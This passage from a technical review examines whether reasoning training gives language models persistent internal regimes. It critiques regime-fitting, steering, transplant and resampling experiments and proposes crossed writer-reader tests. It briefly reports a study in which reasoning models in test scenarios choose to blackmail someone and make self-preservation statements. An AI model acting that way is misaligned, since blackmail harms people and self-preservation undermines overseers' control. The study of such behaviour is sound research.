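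The third control used the encoder retrained with random partners, again with five regimes. The reasoning models were still more persistent in all 12 combinations, and their average lead grew from 0.15 to 0.20 because the change mostly lowered the base models' scores. The lead was smallest for Qwen-14B on MATH-500, where it shrank from 0.07 to 0.01. The difference therefore doesn't come from the pairing of neighbours, but it could still come from the bias towards giving each trace its own area.

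The last control varied the strength of the prior on the transition matrix and then removed the prior entirely. The effective number of regimes changed by at most 0.10, and the distance and the spectral gap each changed by less than 0.01. This is unsurprising, since the prior doesn't favour persistence.

### Longer traces and shorter sentences

None of these controls accounts for trace length. A stay in a regime ends when the trace ends, so longer traces allow longer stays. Suppose two models both have a persistence of 0.9. A trace of 6 sentences would contain 1.5 stays on average, lasting 4 sentences each, while a trace of 60 sentences would contain 6.9 stays, lasting 8.7 sentences each. Average stays can therefore differ by a factor of two even when the models are equally likely to switch regimes after each sentence. Persistence avoids this problem because it counts pairs of neighbouring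 sentences.

Sentence length affects both measures. Suppose a phase of calculation takes about 60 words in either model. If the base model writes 20-word sentences, the phase lasts 3 sentences and persistence is about 0.67. If the reasoning model writes 10-word sentences, it lasts 6 sentences and persistence is about 0.83. That rise is larger than the one in the Llama pair. Such an effect is plausible because reasoning traces contain many short remarks like "Wait" and "Let me check that". Measuring stays in tokens as well as sentences would show how much sentence length matters.

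The encoder's apparently weaker separation of regimes in base models, described earlier, could push the comparison in the same direction.

### Do the regimes match stages of reasoning?

Harrasse and colleagues defined a list of reasoning stages, such as setting up the problem, planning, computing and checking, and used a separate language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to assign each sentence in GSM8K traces to a stage. In Qwen-1.5B, a single regime contained 78% of the sentences that handle uncertainty and 68% of those that check the work. Qwen-14B had separate regimes for these two stages. In all three models, sentences that state the final answer had their own regime, while planning and setup sentences were spread over several.

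These figures are well above chance. With three to five regimes in use, as in this pair's GSM8K fits, one regime would hold about a fifth to a third of any stage's sentences by chance. But a regime could match a stage because sentences of that stage use similar words. The activation at the end of "Let me check this" should resemble the activation at the end of other such sentences, whether or not the network is in a lasting state of checking. Harrasse and colleagues don't compare the match before and after fine-tuning, so their result isn't evidence that training created the match.

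They used only GSM8K for this analysis because they had found similar regimes on different benchmarks. To compare the benchmarks, they had trained one encoder on GSM8K, applied it to the other three and fitted four regimes to each. The transition matrices for GSM8K, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro had similarity scores of at least 0.85 out of 1, while MATH-500 matched less well. However, the score can be high even when persistence differs substantially. For example, two four-regime chains with persistences of 0.90 and 0.75 have a similarity of 0.88 if each switches evenly among its other regimes, although regimes last an average of 10 sentences in the first and 4 in the second.

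The match with reasoning stages also conflicts with another study. In *Reasoning Phases Are Continuous, Not Discrete*, Gupta and Kumar fitted switching linear models to layer 16 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the distilled model in the Llama pair, using 997 traces on problems from the MATH benchmark. They measured agreement between the fitted states and the phases of reasoning by normalised mutual information, which is 0 when the state gives no information about the phase and 1 when the two match completely. It never exceeded 0.005. The states instead followed the position of a sentence or token in the trace and patterns in token type.

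The studies may have reached different results because they compressed the activations differently. Gupta and Kumar found that the main directions of variation, which PCA keeps, were unrelated to the directions that distinguish phases. PCA would therefore discard most of the signal, while the encoder used by Harrasse and colleagues may keep it. The studies also used different layers and problems. Gupta and Kumar conclude that reasoning is a continuous process, but their evidence doesn't establish this, because a method can miss phases that exist. Still, their result makes it risky to assume that the states of a fitted switching model are stages of reasoning without checking. It doesn't address whether fine-tuning makes regimes last longer, and nobody seems to have independently repeated the comparison between reasoning models and their base models yet.

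In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) find that mathematical reasoning moves through an ordered series of regions in activation space, one for each step, and that deeper layers separate these regions more clearly. Base models already have this ordered structure. They report that reasoning training mainly speeds up the approach to the regions associated with ending the solution. This weakens any claim that fine-tuning creates an ordered sequence of stages, though it could still change how long each stage lasts.

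### How well do regimes predict the next activation?

Regimes give a better fit than a single linear rule in both reasoning and base models, but the improvement is larger in the base model in all six GSM8K and MATH-500 runs for which Harrasse and colleagues report it. The table shows the increase in R².

| Pair | Benchmark | Gain in base model | Gain in reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.049 |
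| Qwen-14B | GSM8K | 0.075 | 0.061 |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 0.088 | 0.039 |
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| Qwen-14B | MATH-500 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 0.116 | 0.042 |

On average, regimes add 0.080 in base models and 0.048 in reasoning models. Someone who thinks training puts the network's activity under the control of regimes would probably have expected them to add more in reasoning models.

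Regimes can last longer even when the gain is smaller, because persistence can reduce the very gain that is meant to be evidence of regimes. In the earlier example, z settles near 2 in one regime and near −2 in the other. If switches are rare, the single rule "the next value equals the present one" is nearly always right, because the present value already shows which regime z is in. Knowing the regime then improves the prediction only around a switch.

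For the same reason, regimes are harder to distinguish from gradual drift in the reasoning models. A model of smooth drift with no regimes would fit their activations nearly as well as the switching model does. At least by this measure, the second condition for reorganisation, that regimes govern later activations, therefore has less support in the reasoning models than in the base models.

#### Applying one model's rules to the other

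Harrasse and colleagues also tested how well rules fitted to one model of a pair predict the other model's traces, using middle layers of the three distilled pairs on GSM8K and SVAMP. They report that the base model's rules lose 25.1% of the fit on reasoning traces, while the reasoning model's rules lose 17.4% on base traces. They conclude from this asymmetry that reasoning traces contain some organisation that the base model's rules don't capture.

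The percentages differ because the starting points differ. The table gives averages over the six combinations.

| Traces | R² with own rules | R² with the other model's rules | Loss in R² | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model's | 0.381 | 0.285 | 0.097 | 25.1% |
| Base model's | 0.548 | 0.452 | 0.096 | 17.4% |

The two losses are about the same in absolute terms. The loss is larger on reasoning traces in three of the six combinations and on base traces in the other three. The asymmetry comes from dividing each loss by the fit of that model's own rules, which is much lower for reasoning traces. R² is already a share of the variation in each set of traces, so there is little need to rescale the losses before comparing them. The result gives little reason to think that reasoning models contain the base model's organisation plus something extra.

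A switching model explains about 55% of the step-to-step variation in base models but only 38% in reasoning models. The lower fit may mean that reasoning traces are less regular, or just that they contain more varied material.

The rules carry over fairly well in both directions, which suggests that the two models' activations evolve in similar ways. Harrasse and colleagues interpret this as evidence that fine-tuning reorganises a scaffold the base model already has. But the shared part may not consist of regimes. Regimes add little to a single linear rule, so most of the fit probably comes from continuity between neighbouring sentences.

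### Persistence during training

Comparing published models doesn't show when the changes arise, so Harrasse and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, using a low-rank adapter of rank 64. They fitted regimes at the last layer after a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the training.

The effective number of regimes rose during the first quarter of training, from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. Around the middle of training, the distance from uniform switching peaked at 0.603 and 0.584, respectively, and the spectral gap was smallest, at 0.065 and 0.078. All three measures then moved partway back.

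Persistence fell over the run. This is awkward for a claim about persistent states, because this is the only experiment in which the researchers controlled the training and could watch the regimes develop. They suggest that persistence may need longer training or updates to all the weights. That is possible, since the published Llama model's trainers used about eight times as many examples and updated all the weights. Part of the fall may also come from the larger number of regimes, especially on MATH-500, where the chance level dropped from 0.50 to 0.11. Fitting the same number of regimes at every checkpoint would help separate these explanations.

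Harrasse and colleagues also infer from this run that the structure is not inherited from pretraining. That is a stronger claim than their reading of the transfer experiment, which is that the base model already has a scaffold. It is also hard to reconcile with the regimes that Carson and Reisizadeh found in models without reasoning training. The run supports the narrower conclusion that imitating reasoning traces quickly changes the number of regimes and how they follow one another.

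### Why RLVR might favour persistence

None of the four pairs isolates the effect of RLVR, so the claim that RLVR favours persistence rests on a theoretical argument. Harrasse and colleagues present that argument only as a possible explanation.

The argument imagines a controller that chooses a regime at each step according to the reward it expects from each one. Let K be the number of regimes. The margin m is the expected reward from staying minus the expected reward from the best alternative, divided by a temperature that sets how random the choice is. If the margin is at least m in all but a share δ of situations, then

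> probability of staying ≥ (1 − δ) / (1 + (K − 1) × exp(−m))

With five regimes, a margin of 3 and δ = 0.1, the probability of staying in the same regime is at least 0.75. With no margin and δ = 0, the lower bound is 0.20, which is chance level.

The formula is correct, but most of the conclusion is already in its assumptions. One assumption is that staying in a regime is usually worth more than switching. RLVR doesn't guarantee this, because it rewards right answers whether they come from staying or switching. After a model finishes a long calculation, for example, checking the result may lead to a right answer more often than calculating further. When it does, the margin for staying is negative. The argument also assumes that the network chooses among a few regimes, which is the point in dispute.

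The claim that pretraining applies no such pressure is also doubtful, because text has long phases. A proof usually continues for many sentences, so tracking whether the text is in a proof helps a model predict the next words. Distillation applies the same pressure through traces in which the teacher calculates or checks for many sentences at a time.

A direct test of the conjecture would compare RLVR models like DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero with their bases. QwQ-32B is the closest to these among the models Harrasse and colleagues studied, and its pair has the smallest increase in distance from uniform switching. We can't tell from one pair with mixed training whether reinforcement learning contributed to that increase or reduced it.

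## Can the regimes be switched, and does switching change the reasoning?

No experiment has yet shown that switching a model's regime changes its reasoning for several sentences, which is the third condition for the mode account. Harrasse and colleagues describe two of their tests as causal. One rearranges labels in their statistical model without changing the network. The other changes a base model's activations, but it lacks the control runs needed to tell whether the change helped, and at the layer they used it probably acts on only one token at a time. Other researchers can make reasoning models check or backtrack more or less often, and some brief interventions affect text long after they end. At least part of that lasting effect seems to come from the text the model has already written.

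### Swapping labels in the fitted model

The state-swap test uses a fitted switching model, in which each regime has its own rule for predicting the next value of the compressed activation z. In the earlier two-regime example, if z is 1.5 in regime 1, the correct rule predicts 1.75 for the next step and the other regime's rule predicts −0.25. Harrasse and colleagues randomly reassigned the rules among the regimes 50 times, without changing the rules themselves. R², which measures how well the model predicts z, fell substantially for every model and benchmark.

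Swapping in another regime's rule will almost inevitably worsen the fit, because least squares fits each rule to its own regime's sentences. The same would happen with a switching model fitted to the smooth Lorenz system. How much the fit worsens shows how much the rules differ, but it can't show that the network uses regimes, because the swap happens after the language model has finished writing and changes nothing inside it.

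The loss is larger in later layers, which Harrasse and colleagues interpret as a sign that regimes consolidate with depth. But they also argue that the upcoming words dominate the final layers. If so, the larger loss may only mean that predictions of different words lie far apart.

### Transplanting regimes into a base model

The second test, policy transplantation, does intervene in the network. It uses the switching model fitted to a reasoning model to shift the activations of the corresponding base model.

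1. The base model writes an answer. Every 20 tokens, a program reads its activation, h, at one layer.
2. The program rescales h using the reasoning model's activation statistics and passes it through the reasoning model's encoder to get z.
3. It assigns z to the nearest of the reasoning model's regimes.
4. It looks up which regime most often comes next in the reasoning model. This is the target.
5. It makes two forecasts of the next z and takes the difference between them, Δz.
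6. A linear decoder converts Δz into a direction in the base model's activations. The program rescales this direction to a set length and adds it to h.

The first forecast averages the regimes' rules, weighted by the probability p(k) that regime k comes next. The second does the same after multiplying the target's probability by e⁸, about 2,981, and rescaling the probabilities to sum to one. If q(k) are the new probabilities and f(k) is the prediction of regime k's rule, then

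> Δz = Σ q(k) f(k) − Σ p(k) f(k)

In the earlier example, suppose z is 1 and the chain is in regime 1, which continues with probability 0.9. The rules for regimes 1 and 2 predict 1.5 and −0.5, so the ordinary forecast is 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.30. The second forecast gives nearly all the weight to regime 1 and comes to 1.50. Because the second forecast is higher, the push is towards higher z, further into regime 1.

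This example is typical, because the target is usually the regime the model is already in. Any regime with more than a 0.5 chance of continuing is most likely to be followed by itself, and in these reasoning models that chance averages about 0.8. So the transplant mostly strengthens the regime that the base model's activation already resembles, and seldom pushes the model toward a different one.

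The strength of the push also carries little information, because the program discards the size of Δz and gives the push a length of 8 whenever h has a length of at least 10. If regime 1 continued with probability 0.99, Δz would be ten times smaller, but the push would be just as long. The timing doesn't match the rules either. They describe moves from the end of one sentence to the end of the next, but the program applies a push every 20 tokens, regardless of where sentences end.

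The choice of layer matters most for the dispute. Harrasse and colleagues intervened at layer 27 of the Qwen-1.5B base model and layer 31 of Llama-8B, which they list as the final layers. They used a forward hook, which normally changes a layer's output. No later layer processes the changed activation, so the intervention can directly affect only the prediction of the next token. Any later effect has to come through the generated text.

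In this form, the transplant resembles cross-sampling more than a switch into a lasting hidden state. It directly changes the prediction at 5% of positions, or 20 tokens in a 400-token answer. If it improves the reasoning, that would support the token-level account at least as well as the mode account.

### Results on problems chosen for failure

Harrasse and colleagues tested the transplant on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. They sampled eight steered answers per problem and measured pass@8. The last column gives the per-attempt success rate that would produce each score if all the problems in a set were equally hard.

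| Base model | Benchmark | Problems | Pass@8 with the transplant | Equivalent success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 50 | 0.60 | 10.8% |
| Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 49 | 0.24 | 3.4% |
| Qwen-1.5B | SVAMP | 27 | 0.22 | 3.1% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 30 | 0.46 | 7.4% |
| Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 50 | 0.33 | 4.9% |
| Llama-8B | MMLU-Pro | 49 | 0.28 | 4.0% |

The base-model score of zero, the baseline for these scores, comes from selecting problems that the base model failed eight times in a row. Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time. It fails all eight attempts with probability 0.9⁸, or 0.43, so the problem has a good chance of entering the test set. Eight fresh attempts would then solve it at least once with probability 0.57, even if the push did nothing.

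The average effect depends on how success rates vary across problems. If they were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the base model would have a 1/9 chance of failing all of its first eight attempts at a randomly chosen problem, and a 1/17 chance of failing all sixteen. Of the problems it failed eight times, it would solve 8/17, or about 47%, in the next eight attempts without help. Real benchmarks may contain more problems with success rates near zero, which would lower this figure. But base models often have low, nonzero success rates, as Yue and colleagues' results at large k showed.

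All six scores could therefore come from resampling alone. Testing this would require eight fresh answers from the unsteered base model to the same problems, with the same prompt and sampling settings. Harrasse and colleagues don't report such a run, so we can't estimate from the table how much the transplant added.

They also don't report pushes of equal size in random directions. If random pushes worked as well, the benefit would come from disturbing the model, not from the reasoning model's regimes. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens reasoning by pushing activations and includes this control, using random directions with the same strength and schedule as the main direction.

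Checking whether the pushes changed any tokens would also be useful. Vitenko found an average activation length of about 900 at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B. If the activations in the transplant were nearly that long, a push of length 8 would change them by only about 1%.

### Discarding poor beginnings

Harrasse and colleagues also used regimes to decide which partly written answers a model should finish. Their method, PrefixGuard, ran on the reasoning models. It first gives each regime a value based on how often traces that pass through it end correctly. The model then writes four beginnings, each up to a quarter of the token budget, and the program scores them on four things:

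- a measure of reasoning quality from the encoder
- the value of the moves between regimes
- how likely those moves are
- how much time the beginning spends in regimes with negative values

The model finishes the best beginning and writes some additional answers from scratch. A second fixed score selects the final answer.

PrefixGuard did better than majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Average accuracy rose from 39.9% to 44.4%. Always picking a correct answer when the pool contained one would have given 66.9%.

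The test sets were small, with 18 to 50 problems per combination, and came from the same collection of problems that the base models had failed eight times. The largest gain was 12.5 points, for Qwen-14B on SVAMP, where majority voting scored 87.5% with a standard deviation of 21.7. Three perfect runs and one run at 50% would give those figures, so one bad run may account for the whole gain. On GSM8K, the same model scored 91.7% with no variation between runs. With 18 problems, that would mean solving 16.5 of them, so the scores may come from even smaller subsets.

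The pattern still suggests that the method's scores somewhat predict which answers will succeed. But the scores combine regimes with other signals, and the method also changes how it selects the final answer. Comparing the method with a classifier trained on the same activations but without regimes would show whether the regimes add anything.

Even if regimes predicted failure perfectly, that wouldn't show that they control reasoning. Suppose a model makes an arithmetic mistake and then writes several confused sentences, which the switching model places in one regime. Discarding beginnings with many sentences in that regime would raise accuracy, because it would discard many of the mistakes. But moving the network out of the regime might change nothing, because the wrong number would still be in the text. PrefixGuard never moves the network out of a regime; it only chooses among texts the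 model has already written.

### Steering one behavior at a time

Adding a steering vector to a reasoning model's activations can change how often the model shows a particular behavior. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied the same three DeepSeek-R1-Distill models as Harrasse and colleagues. They chose behaviors that are more common in distilled models than in ordinary ones, including backtracking, expressing uncertainty and testing examples.

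The models wrote solutions to 500 tasks, and GPT-4o labelled the behaviors in them. To get a vector for each behavior, the researchers averaged the activations over the token just before it and the tokens that expressed it, and subtracted the average over all the text. To choose a layer, they estimated how much adding the vector would change the next-token distribution. The best layers were mostly in the middle of the network, such as layer 12 in the Llama model.

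On 50 new tasks, adding a behavior's vector made that behavior more common, and subtracting it made the behavior less common. Unlike the state swap, this test intervenes on the network, and it shows that these models have directions that influence what kind of step they write. But it measures how much of the text shows a behavior during steering, so it can't show that the behavior would continue afterwards. The vectors also come partly from the words that express each behavior, so adding one may work by making those words more likely.

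*SEAL* (2025) uses a similar vector to reduce checking and changes of approach. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) describes SEAL's procedure. A program splits each trace at blank lines and classifies the pieces by keywords. For example, a piece that starts with "Wait" counts as reflection, and one that starts with "Alternatively" counts as a transition. Pieces that match no keyword count as execution. The steering vector is the average activation at the end of execution pieces minus the average for the other two types. SEAL adds it only at the breaks between pieces.

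Vitenko also steers the model at paragraph breaks, but builds the steering direction by editing written descriptions of the model's activations. Another model describes an activation taken just before a paragraph that expresses doubt, and the description includes a prediction of the text to come. Vitenko replaces the predicted doubt with a prediction that the solution continues, converts the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and takes the difference. The final direction is the average of 35 such differences from one trace.

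Adding the direction to Qwen3-1.7B cut the number of tokens on GSM8K by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by only 0.82 points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size tested. A separate classifier could predict fairly well when a useful check was about to begin, but neither of the two selective versions Vitenko tried improved the balance between length and accuracy. So a single direction can make the model check less often without controlling which checks it skips.

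These experiments come closer to switching regimes than the transplant does, because researchers chose each direction for a known behavior and then saw that behavior change. But they don't connect the directions to fitted regimes. A "checking" direction could raise the chance of starting a check at each paragraph break without putting the network into a checking regime that lasts several sentences.

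### Thinking and NoThinking

Users can switch some reasoning models between two modes. Lu, Chang and Wu (2026), in *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B either write its usual reasoning or leave the reasoning section empty and give the solution directly. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder on layer 13 activations from each mode and compared the 20 most active features in each.

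Those features had a lower average activation in Thinking mode than in NoThinking mode (about 9.0 versus 11.7) but a higher maximum (75 versus 60). The strongest Thinking feature responded to trial and error, such as repeated calculations and phrases like "Let's see", while the strongest NoThinking feature responded to mathematical formatting. Lu and colleagues conclude that the two modes work in fundamentally different ways.

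The comparison can't establish that, because the two autoencoders learned different sets of features from different text. Their activation strengths may not be on the same scale, and the different text could explain the different activations. Running one autoencoder over identical text, once after an empty reasoning section and once without one, would separate the effect of the mode from that of the writing style.

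The researchers also suppressed three of the most active Thinking features, one at a time, while the model reasoned. This did not make the model behave as it does in NoThinking mode. Each time, the model wrote answers that were 107% to 454% longer, used less mathematical notation and almost never put its final answer in the expected box. Remarks such as "Wait" became more common with one feature suppressed and less common with either of the others suppressed.

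Lu and colleagues take this as evidence of fragile coordination among specialised features. But they chose the most active features, so the result may only mean that removing a large part of an activation damages the output. Suppressing other features of similar strength would help distinguish the two explanations. They also cite a 63% fall in lexical diversity as a sign of repetition in the longest answers. The usual measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, so it tends to fall as text gets longer. An answer that grew by 454% without adding any new words would show a fall of 82%.

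### What lasts after a push ends

A prompt can set a mode for an entire answer because the prompt stays in the text. When the model leaves its reasoning section empty, every later token can attend to that empty section, so the mode lasts without the network having to maintain it from one step to the next.

A brief push can also have lasting effects, either through the words the model writes during the push or through stored activations that the model attends to when processing later tokens. If the transplant described above changes only the last layer's output, its effects can last only through the words. A regime in the stronger sense would still affect the model after the push ended, even with the text held fixed.

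In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered models only over a short span starting at the last token of the prompt. Across four models and five tasks, this often had much of the same effect as steering throughout the answer, even when the span was a single token. In some tests, the brief steering affected the format of the final answer after a stretch of reasoning.

They also prove that, under certain conditions, pushing one token can change an attention head's output exactly as adding a word to the prompt would. A push can work like an unwritten instruction that later tokens attend to. The behavioral results don't show how much of the effect comes from this attention and how much from the text written early in the answer.

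In two experiments from *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026), a study that steers models through single neurons, one induced behavior mostly disappeared after the steering ended, while a change of language persisted in 83% to 100% of cases. Text in the new language was enough to keep the model using it. Without any steering, the model continued in that language on 11 of 12 prompts when given an opening in it, compared with none of 12 when it started from its normal opening. Vitenko saw a similar change in Qwen3-1.7B, which switched into Chinese in 37% of its answers to hard problems when steered at full strength.

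Even within one token, adding a steering vector may not quickly produce a change that sustains itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the layers in between had already turned the vector into something else, its effect should have survived the subtraction. In all 14 cases examined, the specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around layers 18 to 25. These were short tasks about words, so they don't show what would happen over a long trace.

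*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) separates the two routes. Researchers steered models at different strengths along a direction for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant something is) while the models wrote descriptions. The models then made a choice, and stronger steering shifted it more. When the researchers ran the same descriptions through the models without steering, the choice still shifted, though generally less. So part of the effect came through the text, and the rest seems to have come through the stored activations.

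The steered text might have interacted with the stored activations, for example if models prefer the two to match. The researchers therefore ran a second version in which the models wrote the descriptions without steering, and steering changed only the stored activations. They also report hidden-state effects in six other models. Of these results, this one comes closest to showing a state that lasts after steering stops, but it concerns a choice made after a description. It doesn't show that steering can keep a model checking, or calculating, through several sentences of a proof.

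## Which activation-level tests would separate the two accounts?

The clearest tests would have both models read the same text, because training can make regimes last longer just by changing one token choice per sentence. Suppose a model writes 25-token sentences, each of which either derives a new result or checks an old one. The first token determines which kind, and the other 24 follow from it. In the base model, each sentence has a 0.7 chance of being the same kind as the one before. Training raises this chance to 0.9 and changes nothing else.

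Training has raised the probability of staying with the same kind of sentence from 0.7 to 0.9. A run of one kind now lasts 10 sentences on average instead of 3.3, so a trace of 200 sentences has about 20 switches instead of 60. Yet training has changed only 4% of positions, with a JS divergence of about 0.03 at each. A study that counted only divergences above 0.1 would find no decision points. Fitting regimes to each model's own text, however, could show persistence rising by 0.20, more than the average rise in any of the four pairs that Harrasse and colleagues compared.

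This difference disappears if both models read the same trace. The wording indicates whether each sentence derives a result or checks one, so both models switch regimes at the same places. Their activations at the end of a sentence would still differ slightly, because the trained model assigns a higher probability than the base model to the next sentence being of the same kind.

Exact reweighting, as defined earlier, could produce this shift only in fairly short answers. When the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, exact reweighting limits the model's KL divergence from its base to −ln(base success rate), which is 2.3 if the base model succeeds 10% of the time. Each sentence in the example adds 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12, so the model reaches the limit after about 20 sentences. In longer answers, training would have made the habit stronger than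 the reward alone justifies, which can happen when the KL penalty is weak or absent.

### Crossing the writer with the reader

Harrasse and colleagues fitted regimes to text that each model had written itself, so their comparison changes both the model that writes the text and the model that reads it. Even when they applied one model's fitted rules to the other model's traces, each set of activations still came from the model that wrote the text. Separating the two effects requires testing all four combinations of writer and reader. The table shows the persistence expected for each combination in the example above, and in an invented case where training creates a more persistent mode.

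| Writer | Reader | Only token choices change | A new mode as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Base | Trained | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Trained | Base | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Trained | Trained | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The text part of the difference is the average rise when only the writer changes, and the model part is the average rise when only the reader changes. The two parts always add up to the total, which is 0.20 in both columns. In the first column, the text part is 0.20 and the model part is zero. In the second, the text part is 0.075 and the model part is 0.125.

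A model part near zero would count against the claim that training created longer-lasting modes, even if the text part was large. If reading the trained model's text also made the base model's regimes last as long as the trained model's, that would suggest the base model could already enter the same states.

A large model part would count against the reweighting account but wouldn't refute it, because the network's estimate of its chance of success would also persist from sentence to sentence. To check whether this estimate explains the extra persistence, researchers could find the direction in the activations that best predicts a correct answer, remove it, and fit the regimes again. Any extra persistence that remained would be harder to explain as reweighting.

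If researchers train a separate encoder for each of the four combinations of reader and writer, differences between the encoders could look like differences between the models. It would be better to train one encoder and one switching model per reader, on equal amounts of text from both writers, and then use them to label new text from each writer.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) reports a crossed experiment of this kind, though it measured accuracy rather than persistence. It used three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after RLVR. Each version wrote step-by-step solutions to addition problems, then read the others' solutions by teacher forcing and gave an answer. All three readers did about equally well when given the same writer's solutions, and all three did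 better with solutions from the RLVR version, so that version's advantage came mostly from the text it wrote.

This result fits the token-level account but is limited evidence about modes. Dalton acknowledges that a finished solution to an addition problem often contains the answer, so a reader may only have to copy it. The problems had at most six digits, and the analysis excluded unfinished solutions, which were common for the RLVR version on the longest problems. The earliest version had already learned from reasoning examples, so the experiment doesn't include a base model.

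#### When borrowed text weakens the effect

A model part near zero could also mean that a model doesn't enter its usual mode when it reads text it would not have written. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns and similar ideas into the traces of reasoning models in scenarios where the models may choose to blackmail someone. Sentences written by hand or copied from other traces changed the final decision very little. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

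Text that a model didn't write can affect internal measurements too. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) scored a mechanism inside distilled models on traces the models wrote and on the teacher's traces for the same inputs. One model scored 0.904 on its own traces and 0.724 on the teacher's, but it finished only 41 of its 150 traces. In three runs of another model, the two scores differed by at most 0.03.

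One remedy is to use only text that both models could plausibly have written. This should be fairly easy for an RLVR model and its base, since their predictions agree at most positions. For a distilled model, it would exclude much of the text on which the models differ most, so researchers should report how the model part changes as the text becomes less natural for the model reading it.

### Adding a few of the trained model's tokens

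Cross-sampling, which recovered most of the accuracy gain from RLVR, can also show whether a few tokens are enough to make regimes last longer. Researchers would run both models on text that mixes the two models' tokens, then fit regimes to each model's activations. As a control, they would use a second set of texts in which the tokens at the same positions are replaced with the base model's own alternatives.

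If training only changed token preferences, regimes in the base model should become about as long on this mixed text as they are on text the trained model wrote alone. The mode account predicts that when both models read the mixed text, regimes will be long in the trained model and shorter in the base model. It would be evidence against the mode account if accuracy and persistence in the base model both rose to the trained model's levels, and against the reweighting account if accuracy rose but persistence hardly changed.

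The result can depend on the threshold for a decision point. In the opening example, a threshold of 0.1 would produce no substitutions, so persistence would stay at 0.7, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that token choices don't affect persistence. Repeating the experiment with thresholds down to about 0.01 would avoid this mistake.

Another test is to stop the substitutions partway through an answer. In the example, the base model would return at once to runs of about 3.3 sentences. If it kept writing long runs instead, the earlier text would have put it into a lasting mode that it already had, and training would have taught the model to trigger that mode rather than created a new one. Forcing the opening word "Alright" may have had a similar effect.

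#### Finding the choices that matter

Resampling directly tests whether a token affects the rest of the answer, which a large divergence doesn't show. It involves generating many continuations from the same point and comparing where they end up. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) did this token by token with GPT-3.5 and found support for "forking tokens", single choices that lead to a different outcome. Macar and colleagues generated 100 continuations from each sentence position and compared the outcomes of those that kept the sentence's meaning with those that did not.

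A model may also bring back an idea after an experimenter removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again whenever the idea reappeared later in the trace, and called the number of rounds needed to keep it out its resilience. In the blackmail scenarios, statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the decision. Planning statements were harder to remove and had larger effects.

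The same approach could test whether a run of checking depends on more than the previous sentence. An experimenter would replace one sentence in a long run of checks with a derivation the model itself had proposed, then let the model continue. In the opening example, the trained model would return to checking in the next sentence only 10% of the time. If a real model returned half the time, its next sentence would depend on something earlier in the trace. The mode account predicts that training makes this return more likely, even when the base and trained models continue from the same text. A return alone would not show a hidden mode, since the model could be attending to the earlier checks.

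### Comparing training methods from one base

Four of the reasoning models discussed earlier started from Qwen2.5-32B, so researchers could run the crossed test on them without any further training. DAPO and the largest Open-Reasoner-Zero model were trained with RLVR, the 32B DeepSeek-R1-Distill model with distillation, and QwQ-32B with both.

If the conjecture that rewards for whole traces favour persistence is right, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero should both show a clear model part. If the model part were near zero in those two but large in the distilled model, the conjecture would be wrong about where persistence comes from, and each account would be roughly right about one kind of training. The strongest evidence against the reweighting account would be a large model part in DAPO at positions where DAPO and its base model predict almost the same next token. If the model part were near zero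 in all four models, the regimes found so far would probably be features of the text.

The results from Venhoff and colleagues give some reason to expect a difference between training methods. Their hybrids recovered much more of the gain for RLVR models than for distilled ones, including in same-size comparisons at 1.5B and 32B. The category vectors also predicted the RLVR models' tokens better on all three sets of held-out text. But these measurements concern individual steps, so they don't show how long either kind of model stays in a regime.

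Published models also differ in their training data. A cleaner experiment would start four training runs from the same base model with the same problems:

- RLVR
- imitation of a stronger model's solutions
- imitation of the base model's own correct solutions
- ordinary next-token training on mathematical text

The third run would separate the effect of reward from the effect of learning on the model's own text, and the fourth would show how much persistence comes from exposure to mathematics. Researchers should compare the three reasoning runs at equal accuracy, because the same number of training steps can produce very different gains.

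Measuring persistence at several training checkpoints would show whether it grows with accuracy. Every checkpoint should be run on the same set of traces, because otherwise changes in the model's writing would be mixed with changes in its activations. If long-lasting regimes help cause the improvement, persistence should rise before accuracy or alongside it. A steady gain in accuracy while persistence stayed flat would be evidence against that causal role. Harrasse and colleagues saw persistence fall in the one run they followed, but each checkpoint may have been run on different text.

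Dalton chose Olmo-3 because its developers released checkpoints from every stage of post-training, which makes it a practical place to begin. But its RLVR stage follows supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so any change during that stage would show RLVR's effect on a model that has had both, not on a base model.

### Does the regime predict more than the words do?

If regimes control reasoning, knowing the current regime should help predict when the model will next change direction, beyond what the text alone predicts. A test would need to define "the text alone" carefully, because anyone with the model's weights could compute the regime from the text. Harrasse and colleagues leave the link between regime changes and uncertain decision points to future work.

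A practical comparison would use three predictors:

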